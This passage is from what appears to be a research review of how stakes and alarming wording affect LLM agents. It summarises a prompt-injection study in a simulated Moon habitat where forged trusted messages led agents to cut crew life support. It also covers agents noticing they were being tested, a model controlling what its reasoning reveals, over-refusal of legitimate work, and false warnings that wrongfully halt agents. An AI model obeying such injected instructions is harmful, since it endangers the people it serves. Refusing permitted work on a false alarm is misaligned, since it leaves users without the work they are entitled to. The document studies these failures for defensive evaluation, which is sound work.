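GPT-6 was allowed more tool calls per watch than GPT-5.6, but that doesn't explain the improvement. With the original limit, the Luna and Sol variants of GPT-5.6 issued a shutdown in 10 of 11 episodes, and those of GPT-6 did so in 1 of 11. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) likewise describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

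It is less clear how far the improvement extends. Habdank tested GPT-6 with the storyline that had worked on GPT-5.6 and did not develop a new one. GPT-6 might resist this kind of attack in general, or it might have a different weakness that nobody looked for. Habdank also did not test it with the three storylines under which GPT-5.6 Luna had kept life support off to the end in 15 of 16 trusted episodes.

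TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests with planted instructions, attacks on the three GPT-5.6 variants succeeded about 3 to 4 per cent of the time. In the habitat, attacks on the same family succeeded 94 per cent of the time under the trusted framing. Under the peer and unlabeled framings with the same prompt, they succeeded 2 times in 36, which is close to OpenAI's figure. The match may be a coincidence, since attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded far more often under the peer framing with the original prompt. As an estimate for the habitat, OpenAI's figure would have been badly wrong for the trusted channel and roughly right for some of the others.

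### Signs of a simulation

An agent that thinks the crew are imaginary doesn't believe lives are at stake, so Habdank tried to remove anything that gave the simulation away. In early runs, agents noticed that equipment readings started at zero, timestamps counted up from the start of the simulation, and two readings could have identical timestamps. The crew also had placeholder names. One agent identified BioSim from its naming conventions, and another found the simulator's files, saw that the attack was labelled as test material, and refused it.

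Habdank let the habitat run for a day before the agent arrived, used real calendar dates, and made the clock advance with every tool call. Habdank also gave the crew the names of living astronauts and the equipment realistic names, removed the agent's access to the files, and fixed faults such as crew members briefly vanishing from their compartments.

Judging by the agents' reports, this worked. Words such as "simulation" appeared in the reports from only three of the 672 episodes, and never before the attack. But some models also return a trace of their reasoning, and in those traces Grok 4.7 referred to a simulation before the attack began in 54 of 72 episodes (75 per cent). With the same prompt, Grok 4.6 did so in 6 of 84 (7 per cent). GPT-6 Luna did so in 34 per cent of episodes, GPT-6 Sol in 20 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 3 per cent.

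Grok 4.7 agents that mentioned a simulation did not consistently act safely or unsafely. Under the trusted framing, five of the six agents had mentioned one before the attack, and all six cut life support. Under the peer framing, five of six had also mentioned one, but none cut life support.

Suspicion of a simulation might still have contributed to the shutdowns. Grok 4.7 was told that the habitat was a rehearsal, and a model that already suspects a simulation has less reason to reject that story. If it believed that nobody could die, it would have seen the same stakes in the lethal and harmless requests, and its behaviour would reveal little about how it treats human life. Grok 4.6's behaviour is some evidence against this explanation, because that model rarely mentioned a simulation and also cut life support in every trusted episode.

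A keyword count is a crude measure, since an agent can recognise a test without writing the keyword, or write it while thinking about the plant as an engineering model. The low figure for GPT-6 Astra is especially hard to interpret, because OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. GPT-5.6 and the Claude models returned no reasoning traces. The experiment therefore cannot show whether GPT-6 did better than GPT-5.6 because it was harder to fool or because it recognised a test more often.

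### Whether grave stakes make agents careful

Two studies without an attacker found that higher stakes did make agents behave better. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put somewhat older models in dilemmas where breaking a rule would help them finish a job or avoid being shut down. The models eventually broke the rule in 70.3 per cent of runs when lives or major losses were at stake, and in 88.2 per cent when the worst outcome was a minor fine. In *ManagerBench* (2025), models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people rated as more harmful, although many still did badly.

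Even with lives or major losses at stake, models broke the rules 70 per cent of the time, which is still a high rate. They also broke the rules more often in healthcare (79 per cent) than in coding (70 per cent), though Wang and colleagues had only four scenarios in each domain. A serious-sounding workplace can therefore coincide with worse behaviour, even in a study where higher stakes improved it.

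These results don't necessarily conflict with Habdank's. In the dilemmas, nobody disputed what was at stake or who was responsible. In the habitat, the agent received messages claiming that the crew weren't really there or were somebody else's responsibility, not that they should die. An agent that accepts either claim no longer has a reason to take extra care. Habdank suggests this explanation but did not test it. The explanation fits another of Wang and colleagues' results, in which models broke the rules in 57.6 per cent of runs when told that they would be held responsible, and in 76.9 per cent when told that the user would be.

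If the explanation is right, an agent's caution about danger is only as reliable as its beliefs about the situation, which a forger tries to change. An agent in a control room might double-check an order to silence a reactor alarm, yet obey it if told in a forged message that the reactor is shut down for a drill. To test this, an experiment could give agents the same false story, vary how strongly the instruments contradict it, and record whether the agents check the instruments before acting.

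Habdank's experiment had only one setting, so it can't show whether a lunar habitat makes agents more careful than a warehouse would. But it does count against relying on the danger itself as a safeguard. Relying on danger means expecting that, in the formula for expected harm, *N* × *p* × *h*, the chance that an attack succeeds (*p*) falls as the harm it would do (*h*) rises. In the habitat, *p* depended mostly on whether the agent had been told to trust the channel. The operator of a dangerous plant can control that directly, by deciding outside the model which channels may change a duty that protects lives.

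## Tests of whether alarming words change refusal

Both requests in Habdank's Moon habitat scenario used words such as "oxygen" and "crew", but the stakes differed. A test of vocabulary has to keep the danger the same and change the wording from alarming to plain. Sehwag and colleagues did this with the names of tools, and found that o4-mini chose harmful tools far more often when they had harmless-sounding names. Most other research on alarming words concerns chatbots that refuse harmless questions.

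### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

XSTest, a benchmark from 2023, consists of 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. A model might mistake a question about how to kill a frozen computer program for an unsafe request. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) describes XSTest as the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal. XSTest's designers attributed over-refusal to *lexical overfitting*, which *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) defines as sensitivity to certain words rather than to meaning.

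A later benchmark, OR-Bench, applied the same idea to 80,000 requests and 32 models. Models that scored as safer also tended to refuse more harmless requests, so some of their apparent safety may have come from refusing more requests overall.

Current models have almost stopped refusing XSTest requests. In August 2026, to prepare for an experiment on persuasion, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, put requests from several public benchmarks to six models. The models refused only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of the XSTest requests. They refused 6.2 to 32.8 per cent of OR-Bench-Hard, the part of OR-Bench that is hardest for models, and 15.2 to 45.2 per cent of FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless requests that look toxic.

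Models may now understand the kind of wording XSTest uses, or developers may have trained them on very similar requests. Some of the refusals behind the high rates on the newer collections may also be defensible, because Jordan relied on the benchmarks' own labels for which requests are harmless.

Jordan also found that some refusals come from a separate filter, which some providers run and which can block a request before the model finishes answering. On OR-Bench-Hard, Claude Opus 5 itself refused 6.2 per cent of requests and the filter blocked another 17.4 per cent, so the filter accounted for nearly three quarters of the refusals a user would see. As with the approval software in NRT-Bench, a score that doesn't separate the two applies only to the model and filter together.

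### False warnings that stop an agent

An attacker can also use alarming words to stop an agent from doing legitimate work. In the warehouse, a forged safety notice might keep the agent from restarting the refrigeration after a routine defrost, which would let the peas thaw.

Xiao tested this kind of attack with tasks from AgentAbstain, a benchmark that pairs tasks an agent should carry out with similar tasks it should decline. Xiao took tasks the agent should carry out and planted a false warning in a document or other text it had to read. The warning announced an "urgent compliance hold" and told the agent not to publish, send, submit or execute anything. It said it came from an unverified outside source, and the official records showed no such restriction. The right response was therefore to carry out the task, after checking the records if necessary.

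The warning reached the agent in 51 of the 63 task pairs that Xiao considered, across about 21 simulated environments. In the other 12, the software discarded the planted text. Xiao ran the 51 tasks with and without the warning, first with the original system prompt and then with an added instruction to put caution first. A wrongful halt is a task that the agent completed without the warning but failed with it.

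| Model | Wrongful halts, original prompt | Wrongful halts, caution first | Completed without warning, original prompt | Completed without warning, caution first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% | 98% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% | 88% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% | 96% | 96% |

The caution instruction made all three models stop more readily. Gemini 3 Flash had the fewest wrongful halts under the original prompt and the most under the cautious one, so a team that tested only the original prompt would have recommended it. When there was no warning, it completed just as many tasks with the caution instruction as without it.

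GPT-5.4 seems to have changed the least, partly because of how the measure works. With the caution instruction, it failed more tasks even without a warning, and those tasks can't count as wrongful halts. Among the tasks it completed without the warning, the warning stopped it in 31 per cent with the original prompt and 58 per cent with the caution instruction. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures are 10 and 90 per cent.

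Xiao ran each task only once per condition, and GPT-5.4 judged all the final responses, including its own. These weaknesses probably don't explain the result for Gemini 3 Flash. Despite the warning, it completed 41 tasks only under the original prompt and no tasks only under the caution instruction.

The bigger problem is that the caution instruction required agents to look for any warning, hold or compliance notice, and to stop if they found one. The planted text was a compliance hold, so the agents were largely doing as instructed. The experiment is good evidence that indiscriminate caution gives an attacker an easy way to stop work, but weaker evidence that models react to alarming words alone.

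Xiao's instruction began by telling the agent that it operated in a "high-stakes setting". A realistic system prompt for a dangerous workplace could easily contain similar wording, so the instruction still matters for comparing settings.

Xiao also tested a more selective form of caution, labelling each source with a level of trust and telling the agents to check any warning from an untrusted source against official records or the document itself. In 15 document-analysis tasks containing a false warning, DeepSeek V4 Pro's completion rate rose from 27 per cent under the caution-first instruction to 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 13 to 100 per cent, and GPT-5.4's from 33 to 73 per cent. Forging the trust label made little difference in these tasks. In the transcripts Xiao examined, agents were checking the warning against the records instead of relying on the label.

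The improvement was less consistent in a second environment, where agents wrote and published documents. GPT-5.4 completed only 38 per cent of these tasks with the checking instruction, compared with 31 per cent with the caution-first one. Xiao also gave agents material that really was confidential, to see whether the checking instruction made them careless with it. GPT-5.4 leaked it in 2 of 7 publishing tasks with the original prompt and 3 of 7 with the checking instruction, while Gemini 3 Flash's leaks fell from 4 to 1. Seven tasks are too few to show whether the instruction made leaks more or less likely.

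### One restriction in two wordings

In a separate experiment, Xiao came closer to isolating the effect of vocabulary. A document was under a *litigation hold*, meaning a company had to preserve it for a court case. One version of the task announced the hold in capital letters, with phrases such as "strictly prohibited" and "do not proceed". The other version stated plainly that the document was an exhibit in an active case, that the opposing side had demanded it, and that the legal department had added it to the hold. In both versions, the agent was meant to withhold the document.

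DeepSeek V4 Pro halted in all seven tasks with the warning and in none with the facts. GPT-5.4 halted in 95 per cent of runs with the warning and 48 per cent with the facts, over three runs of each task. Gemini 3 Flash halted in three of the seven tasks with the warning and in one with the facts. Only the DeepSeek difference is too large to attribute to chance.

The effect didn't replicate consistently in the publishing environment. The difference between the wordings disappeared for DeepSeek V4 Pro, stayed at 43 percentage points for GPT-5.4, and slightly reversed for Gemini 3 Flash. None of these three results is statistically significant, but that means little because there were only seven tasks. Xiao's test can reach the usual 5 per cent level only if at least six of them change, all in the same direction.

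DeepSeek's difference fell from 100 points to zero, which is harder to dismiss. This suggests that the effect of wording on a model can depend on the environment or the task. If so, researchers can't measure the effect of alarming words once, in an office setting, and then subtract it from a nuclear benchmark's score.

The two wordings also differed in more than tone. As Xiao acknowledges, the warning stated what the agent must not do, while the agent had to infer this from the factual version. The inference wasn't obvious, because a litigation hold ordinarily stops people from destroying a document but not necessarily from sharing it. Xiao says the required response was a rule of the experiment, not a claim about the law. DeepSeek may therefore have interpreted the facts correctly and still not inferred that it should stop.

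A third version would help, in which a calm sentence says that nobody may distribute the document. If agents halted as often for the calm prohibition as for the capital letters, they would need clear instructions, not alarming ones. If they halted less often for the calm prohibition, the tone itself would have an effect.

### Other changes of wording

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, studied a much larger set of requests, though they did not specifically test alarming words. They took 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks and prepared five forms of each: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They sent these to five models that are now fairly old: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

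No form of the requests consistently drew the most harmful answers. Zhou and colleagues compared each of the four new forms with the original for each model, and only 6 of the 20 differences were significant. Five of those were reductions in harmful answers. The one significant increase was in GPT-4o-mini, which gave harmful answers to 7.6 per cent of the original requests and 13.5 per cent of the Chinese translations.

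Answers to individual requests changed much more between forms than the averages did. Depending on the model, 5.4 to 13.0 per cent of the 370 requests got a safe answer in their original form but a harmful one in at least one other form. Randomness doesn't seem to be the cause, because no safe answer became harmful when Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests to two of the models five times each. They used the lowest randomness setting, though, so repeated answers could vary more in normal use.

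As a control, Zhou and colleagues reworded the 250 harmless requests from XSTest in the same ways. For 6 to 18 per cent of these requests, the models answered the original but refused at least one reworded version. Rewording therefore produced both new harmful answers and new refusals. The harmful and harmless requests covered different topics, so the results don't show which kind of error is more common.

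Adding more forms would raise these percentages, because each form gives the model another chance to fail. The percentages don't mean that models are generally less safe than their answers to the original requests indicate. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 14.9 per cent of the original requests and to between 6.5 and 14.3 per cent of the requests in each other form. Some of that apparent improvement may be misleading, because only about 82 per cent of the indirect questions kept the original harmful intent.

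The risk is greatest for benchmarks with few scenarios. Many of the changes cancel out over 370 requests, but they may not over ten scenarios that are each worded only one way.

### A direction for caution inside a model

Researchers can also look for signs of caution inside the model. Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave it 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. They then subtracted one average from the other:

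*v* = average activations for high-stakes prompts − average activations for low-stakes prompts

The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible activations. Cahyono and Subramanian added a multiple of *v* to the model's activations, or subtracted one, while the model answered a new question. They report that adding *v* made the answers more hesitant, subtracting it made them more confident, and larger multiples produced larger changes.

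There is little evidence that this is how a dangerous setting makes a model careful. The examples that Cahyono and Subramanian give are also rather odd. When asked whether to go for a walk or do some stretching, the altered model advised the user to think carefully before buying a laptop. When the prompt was about leaving a stable job to become an artist, even the unaltered model replied with advice about leaving an abusive partner. Adding *v* may have confused the model as well as making it cautious.

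High-stakes questions tend to contain more alarming words than low-stakes ones, so *v* could represent the danger, the vocabulary or both, and even a reliable effect wouldn't show that the model was responding to danger. The ammonia alarm and the canteen freezer could help separate the two. If *v* represents danger, activations should lie further along it for a calmly worded ammonia leak than for a frightening description of thawing food, and the order should be reversed if it represents vocabulary.

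### Legitimate questions in sensitive fields

If a dangerous-sounding subject were enough to make models refuse, they should also refuse many ordinary questions from doctors, biologists and security staff. Several recent benchmarks test whether they do.

*HealMed* (2026) asked four models open-ended medical questions in nine languages, and *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results on 144 harmless biology questions, some about sensitive topics. Weidener and colleagues asked 19 models for help designing proteins. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in a competition. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* covers national security, including chemical and nuclear weapons, and scores models on both harmful answers and how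 often they refuse harmless requests.

| Field | Source | Legitimate requests refused, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | *HealMed* | 0 to 0.44% |
| Mental health | *HealthBench-Psych* | 0 to 1.6% |
| General biology | *Beam Model Technical Report* | 0 to 2.8% |
| Protein design | Weidener and colleagues | 0 to 91.5% |
| Network defence | Campbell and colleagues | 6.6 to 19.5% |
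| National security | Scale Labs | 0.06 to 21.8 (score out of 100) |

(The general biology figure counts every answer that departed from the benchmark's expectation for a harmless question.)

The table shows that medical vocabulary rarely triggers refusal in the models tested, but it doesn't rank the fields, because the benchmarks tested different models. Models may even be too willing to answer medical questions. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models altered medical evidence and found no refusals in the 1,600 answers it checked, even for potentially hazardous questions.

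None of these figures gives a rate for legitimate nuclear questions alone, because the headline scores in *FORTRESS* combine nuclear topics with others. None of them covers aviation either. For chemistry, Weidener and colleagues cite an older test of questions about controlled substances, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73 per cent and a Mistral model attempted all of them. So a low attack success rate in a simulated control room could come from a general tendency to refuse to discuss reactors.

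The two biology results differ widely, even though both sets of questions were harmless. The models tested in *RefusalBench* may have been more restrictive, but the type of task also mattered. The benchmark's harmless requests all concerned human proteins with no known security risk. Anthropic's models refused 10 per cent of requests for help predicting a protein's structure and 84 per cent of requests for help designing an enzyme. "Biology" is therefore too broad to have a single over-refusal rate, and the same may be true of "nuclear" or "finance".

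For each harmless request, Weidener and colleagues also wrote two riskier versions, with the same task but a protein from a more dangerous organism. Across all 19 models, refusals rose from 20 per cent for the harmless proteins to 42 per cent for the most dangerous group. But the wording changed along with the danger, so the rise could reflect either one. In the example they print, the most dangerous version calls its target a toxin and a "select agent", an official US term for certain dangerous organisms and toxins.

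Campbell and colleagues found that models refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2 per cent of the others. The refusal rate was 2.72 times as high with these words, although every request came from somebody defending a network. They tested older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and didn't compare versions of the same request with and without the alarming words. Students who were analysing malicious software would have used more of these words, so some of the difference may come from the task rather than the wording.

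Those words can't explain most of the refusals. The overall refusal rate was 12.2 per cent, which implies that only about 5 per cent of requests contained the words, so they would account for roughly one refusal in eight. Campbell and colleagues likewise found that alarming words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical summary of the whole request predicted them well. The models seem to have refused requests that generally resembled harmful ones. Replacing "reactor" with a milder word might therefore change very little if the rest of the scenario still sounds dangerous.

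Models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they were authorised, against 11.6 per cent of other requests. When the researchers removed these claims from the same set of tasks, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent. The models may have learned that attackers often claim authority. Distrusting such claims is useful against a forged message from a manager, but it would also hinder a real one.

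### Why refusal counts need matching legitimate tasks

An agent that stops whenever it reads something alarming will resist a forged order to switch off a reactor alarm, but it will also give in to Xiao's false warnings. But Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Into the Gray Zone* that expert context in a field can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests in that field. The warehouse company therefore can't correct a nuclear benchmark's score just by assuming that the nuclear vocabulary made the agent more careful.

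Counting refusals of harmful requests doesn't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any safe model should refuse, and both Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 refused them every time. But Kimi also refused 91.5 per cent of the harmless requests, while Grok refused 3 per cent.

An agent can also look safer in one setting than in another because it refuses more orders of every kind there. In an invented example, an agent refuses 95 per cent of forged orders in a control room and 80 per cent in a warehouse. The attack success rates are 5 and 20 per cent, so the agent looks four times as safe in the control room. But suppose it also refuses 70 per cent of genuine orders in the control room and only 10 per cent in the warehouse. The gap between its refusal rates for forged and genuine orders is then 25 points in the control room and 70 in the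 warehouse, so the agent is much better at telling them apart in the warehouse.

To test whether alarming words change refusal, a benchmark has to make its genuine orders sound as alarming as its forged ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark of security risks in English and Korean, pairs each harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar keywords. An agent benchmark could do the same by putting "reactor" and "emergency" in both genuine and forged orders. It should then measure refusal by the agent's tool calls, because Cartagena and Teixeira found agents that attempted the forbidden call and then refused in words.

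Researchers should report the refusal rates for forged and genuine orders as well as the gap between them, because the gap treats a missed forgery and a refused genuine order as equally bad. That weighting might be acceptable in a warehouse, but probably not in a nuclear plant.

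## Questionnaires on stakes, risk and nuclear decisions

Xiao compared an alarming and a factual wording on only seven tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Researchers can make far more comparisons with a questionnaire, in which the model reads a scenario and picks one of several written options. The model has no tools, no attacker writes to it, and its choice has no consequences. But researchers can change one detail and keep the rest word for word the same, which is rare in agent benchmarks.

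### One crisis, nine countries

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, started from 151 scenarios written by two experts in international relations. About half concern a crisis that might escalate. The rest concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build a weapon. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advises and adding framing sentences. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, shuffling the answer options every time.

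In the crisis scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The scenarios had no correct answer. The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 per cent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 per cent (GLM-4.7) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers.

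Models often gave different answers when the same crisis prompt was repeated. All five answers to a prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. About a quarter of the time, repeating a prompt switched a model's answer between a conventional and a nuclear response, or between restraint and a nuclear threat. So if researchers asked each question once in two different settings, many answers would change even if the setting had no effect.

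On average, the models chose the nuclear options in 10 per cent of answers when advising the United States and 31 per cent when advising North Korea. The rate rose from 13 to 55 per cent for GLM-4.7 and from 8 to 14 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In log-odds, these increases are about 2.1 and 0.6, so the effect of country depends on the model on either scale. The gap between these two models would be about 4 points in a benchmark that used only the United States and 41 points in one that used only North Korea.

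This might be sound judgement or distortion. Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias, because nuclear states have different policies. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers that advised China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. A country's name carries information, as the word "reactor" does, but the benchmark can't show whether a model used that information well.

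The framing sentences had smaller effects. One said that the situation threatened the state's survival, and a second raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. When the second sentence mentioned a strategic strike, the pair increased nuclear choices by 8 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. The researchers never used the survival sentence alone, so the suggestion of a strike could have cancelled any extra caution it produced. It also isn't obvious what a cautious adviser should recommend when a state's survival is threatened.

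Models that behaved alike on one nuclear topic often differed on another. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 gave the most similar answers about escalation, but GLM declined to cooperate on arms control 72 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for DeepSeek. Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, yet declined to cooperate on arms control almost as often as GLM. "Nuclear" is therefore too broad to count as one setting, at least for these questions.

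The fixed options may explain part of this. In the arms control questions, a model could only cooperate or refuse. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

### Small bets and large ones

Money makes it easier to vary the stakes, because a researcher can add zeros to a bet and change nothing else. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. For example, the gamble might pay $5 or $15, which is $10 on average. The researchers varied the sure amount to find the point at which the model switched, called the *certainty equivalent*. They then calculated

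risk premium = (certainty equivalent − expected value) ÷ expected value

A model that switches at $9 has a risk premium of −10 per cent, meaning that it would give up a tenth of the average payoff to avoid the gamble. Here are the approximate results for gambles worth $10 and $10 million on average:

| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million | Sure amount equivalent to the $10 million gamble |
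|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | −8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −5% | −15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5% | −15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −10% | −24% | $7.6 million |

Two smaller or older open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 per cent of zero throughout.

Someone who tested GPT-5.6 Sol only with $10 bets would conclude that it was indifferent to risk, but with the largest bets it would give up about $800,000 on average for certainty. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that companies often try a model on small sums before trusting it with large ones, so they could easily miss this aversion to risk.

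The researchers don't know why the four models avoided risk more as the stakes rose. The models may have copied people, who do the same in the experiments the paper cites, or their training may have taught them caution about serious consequences. They may also have valued the ten-millionth dollar less than the first, which would make the sure amount attractive even to a model with no particular dislike of risk.

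The same study tested whether the subject matters. People can be bold with money and careful with their health, so a financial test may not predict other choices even for humans. The researchers wrote 13 realistic scenarios, including medicine, farming, a pension fund and an AI system's own autonomy. They first measured how each model responded to bare numbers, then used this to predict its answer when a scenario posed a gamble of the same size and spread. Any remaining difference came from the scenario. This is a useful matched control, although it can't adjust for the difference in value between a dose of medicine and a dollar.

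Several recent models barely responded to the scenario. Across 21 test conditions (the 13 scenarios and 8 simpler bets), context shifted the answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13 and GPT-4o in 10. It shifted the answers of their successors, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, in only one, the pension fund. The newer models mostly calculated the average payoff of each option and chose the option with the higher one. When the GPT models chose that option, the share of answers that never discussed the scenario rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

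That looks like measurement invariance, but it may depend on the questions being answerable by calculation. A forged message about a reactor alarm doesn't come with probabilities and payoffs, so the agent can't calculate what to do.

Claude Opus 5 was an exception, becoming more averse to risk in nine of the 13 scenarios, most of all in those about an AI's autonomy, influence, energy and computing power. It was also more sensitive than the other three models to how the choices were presented. On a gamble worth 10 tokens, its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. The paper's text describes Opus 5 as more stable than the other models in this test, but the paper's figures show that it was less stable.

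Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option came first. Refusals were also more common in scenarios about AI (70 per cent) than in those about people (33 per cent). The refusals seem to have come from a safety filter, which returned no explanation. Anyone who compared two domains with the options in a different order in each could have mistaken the order effect for an enormous domain effect.

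Rewording a scenario hardly changed the answers when it stated exactly what would follow from a bad outcome, such as a bridge closing. Answers shifted considerably more when the scenario left the consequences open. A benchmark designer who spells out the danger in the control room but not in the warehouse might get more stable results from the control room for that reason alone.

### When a score has no room to fall

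*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,649 people in the United States. Each question described a request to an AI assistant and offered two responses that favoured different values. In four of the ten scenarios, one response respected the user's autonomy, for example by writing a resignation letter without first questioning the decision.

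The researchers classed two of these scenarios as low-stakes (the resignation letter and a satirical sketch) and two as high-stakes (modifying a drone in a way that could be misused, and replacing chemotherapy with an alternative treatment). People chose autonomy in 54.4 per cent of low-stakes answers and 46.2 per cent of high-stakes ones. The newest GPT, Gemini and Llama models in the study gave about 80 answers each and never chose autonomy at either level. DeepSeek's newest model chose it in 3 of 73 answers.

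It would be easy to conclude that these models ignore stakes. But a rate of zero can't fall any further, so the models would give the same result if they cared a great deal about stakes and simply had a strong preference for the other response. This is a *floor effect*. (At the other end of the scale, where a rate can't rise, it's a ceiling effect.)

A floor effect can hide a response to stakes as strong as the human one, which is a shift of about 0.33 in log-odds. If a model chose autonomy 1 per cent of the time when stakes were low, the same shift would lower its rate to 0.72 per cent when stakes were high. Detecting that difference with the usual 80 per cent power would take about 17,000 independent answers at each level of stakes, and Mitic and colleagues had around 40.

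Results were mixed among the models whose scores were not close to the minimum. Claude's newest model chose autonomy in 28 per cent of low-stakes answers and 14 per cent of high-stakes ones. People also chose autonomy less often when the stakes were high. Grok's newest model chose it in 33 per cent of low-stakes answers and 41 per cent of high-stakes ones. Both differences could be due to chance, because most of these percentages are based on fewer than 40 answers. An older DeepSeek model did distinguish between the levels, choosing autonomy in 18 of 27 low-stakes answers and none of 35 high-stakes ones. Its successor did not, because it had become restrictive about harmless requests as well.

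Even the human result is weak evidence about stakes, because the scenarios weren't matched. In the low-stakes scenarios, people chose autonomy 74 per cent of the time for the satirical sketch but 36 per cent for the resignation letter. In the high-stakes ones, they chose it 55 per cent of the time for the drone and 38 per cent for the chemotherapy. If the researchers had used only the resignation letter and the drone, people would have appeared to favour autonomy more when the stakes were high.

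The nuclear benchmark also has a floor. On whether a state should build nuclear weapons, every model's answer was no at least 99 per cent of the time, and changing the country made no significant difference. However, 17 per cent of Qwen3's answers about Iran recommended a weapon, compared with under 2 per cent for each of the six other countries in the published comparison, so the country may still matter. Floors and ceilings also explain why twelve of Habdank's 23 comparisons between lethal and harmless requests were uninformative. Researchers can avoid the problem by running a small trial first and keeping the questions or attacks that produce mixed outcomes.

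### The same facts in four fields

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, changed how a choice was presented while trying to keep its facts the same. Their benchmark covers moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They rewrote scenarios to emphasise certain values, described the consequences of options as near or distant, or made an option more vivid. As a control, they paraphrased the same material without slanting it.

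The researchers aimed each change at the option the model had originally rejected. In the test of timing, for instance, they gave that option immediate consequences and the preferred option long-term ones. The table shows how often three small, older models then changed their decisions, with the rate for plain paraphrases in brackets.

| Field | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
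| Moral dilemmas | 12% (16%) | 10% (13%) | 26% (13%) |
| Medical triage | 79% (42%) | 56% (13%) | 55% (24%) |
| Legal judgment | 24% (21%) | 23% (18%) | 27% (20%) |
| Personal obligations | 23% (22%) | 15% (22%) | 53% (29%) |

Timing had a large effect in triage for all three models and little or no effect in moral dilemmas for two of them. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same contrast, changing more than 60 per cent of their triage decisions, though the researchers report no paraphrase control for these two. So a wording effect measured in one field can be several times larger or smaller than in another. Xiao's results with warnings in two office environments also suggest this.

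Triage may be a special case, however, because doctors have to decide who needs help first, and a phrase like "right now" could reasonably suggest that one patient is more urgent. If so, the rewriting changed a relevant fact, and the models were right to respond to it. Some of the rewriting for values may have the same problem. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes a contested idea that opens a debate, which many readers would consider a different post.

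Emphasising values had a more even effect across fields, changing 33 to 58 per cent of decisions in each, compared with 12 to 34 per cent for paraphrases. On average, vividness changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did. When the researchers told the models to evaluate the options objectively, the overall rate of changed decisions rose to between 51 and 53 per cent. Choosing randomly between two options would change about half of the decisions, so the instruction may have made the answers more erratic instead of more sensitive to framing.

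### From answers to actions

The questionnaire results on stakes match those of some agent experiments. Recent models took fewer risks as the sums of money grew, much as the agents in Wang and colleagues' dilemmas and in *ManagerBench* behaved better when more harm was possible. But nobody disputed the stakes in the gambles, whereas Habdank's attacker did dispute them in the Moon habitat. A questionnaire can therefore show how a model weighs a danger it believes in, but not how easily someone could talk it out of that belief.

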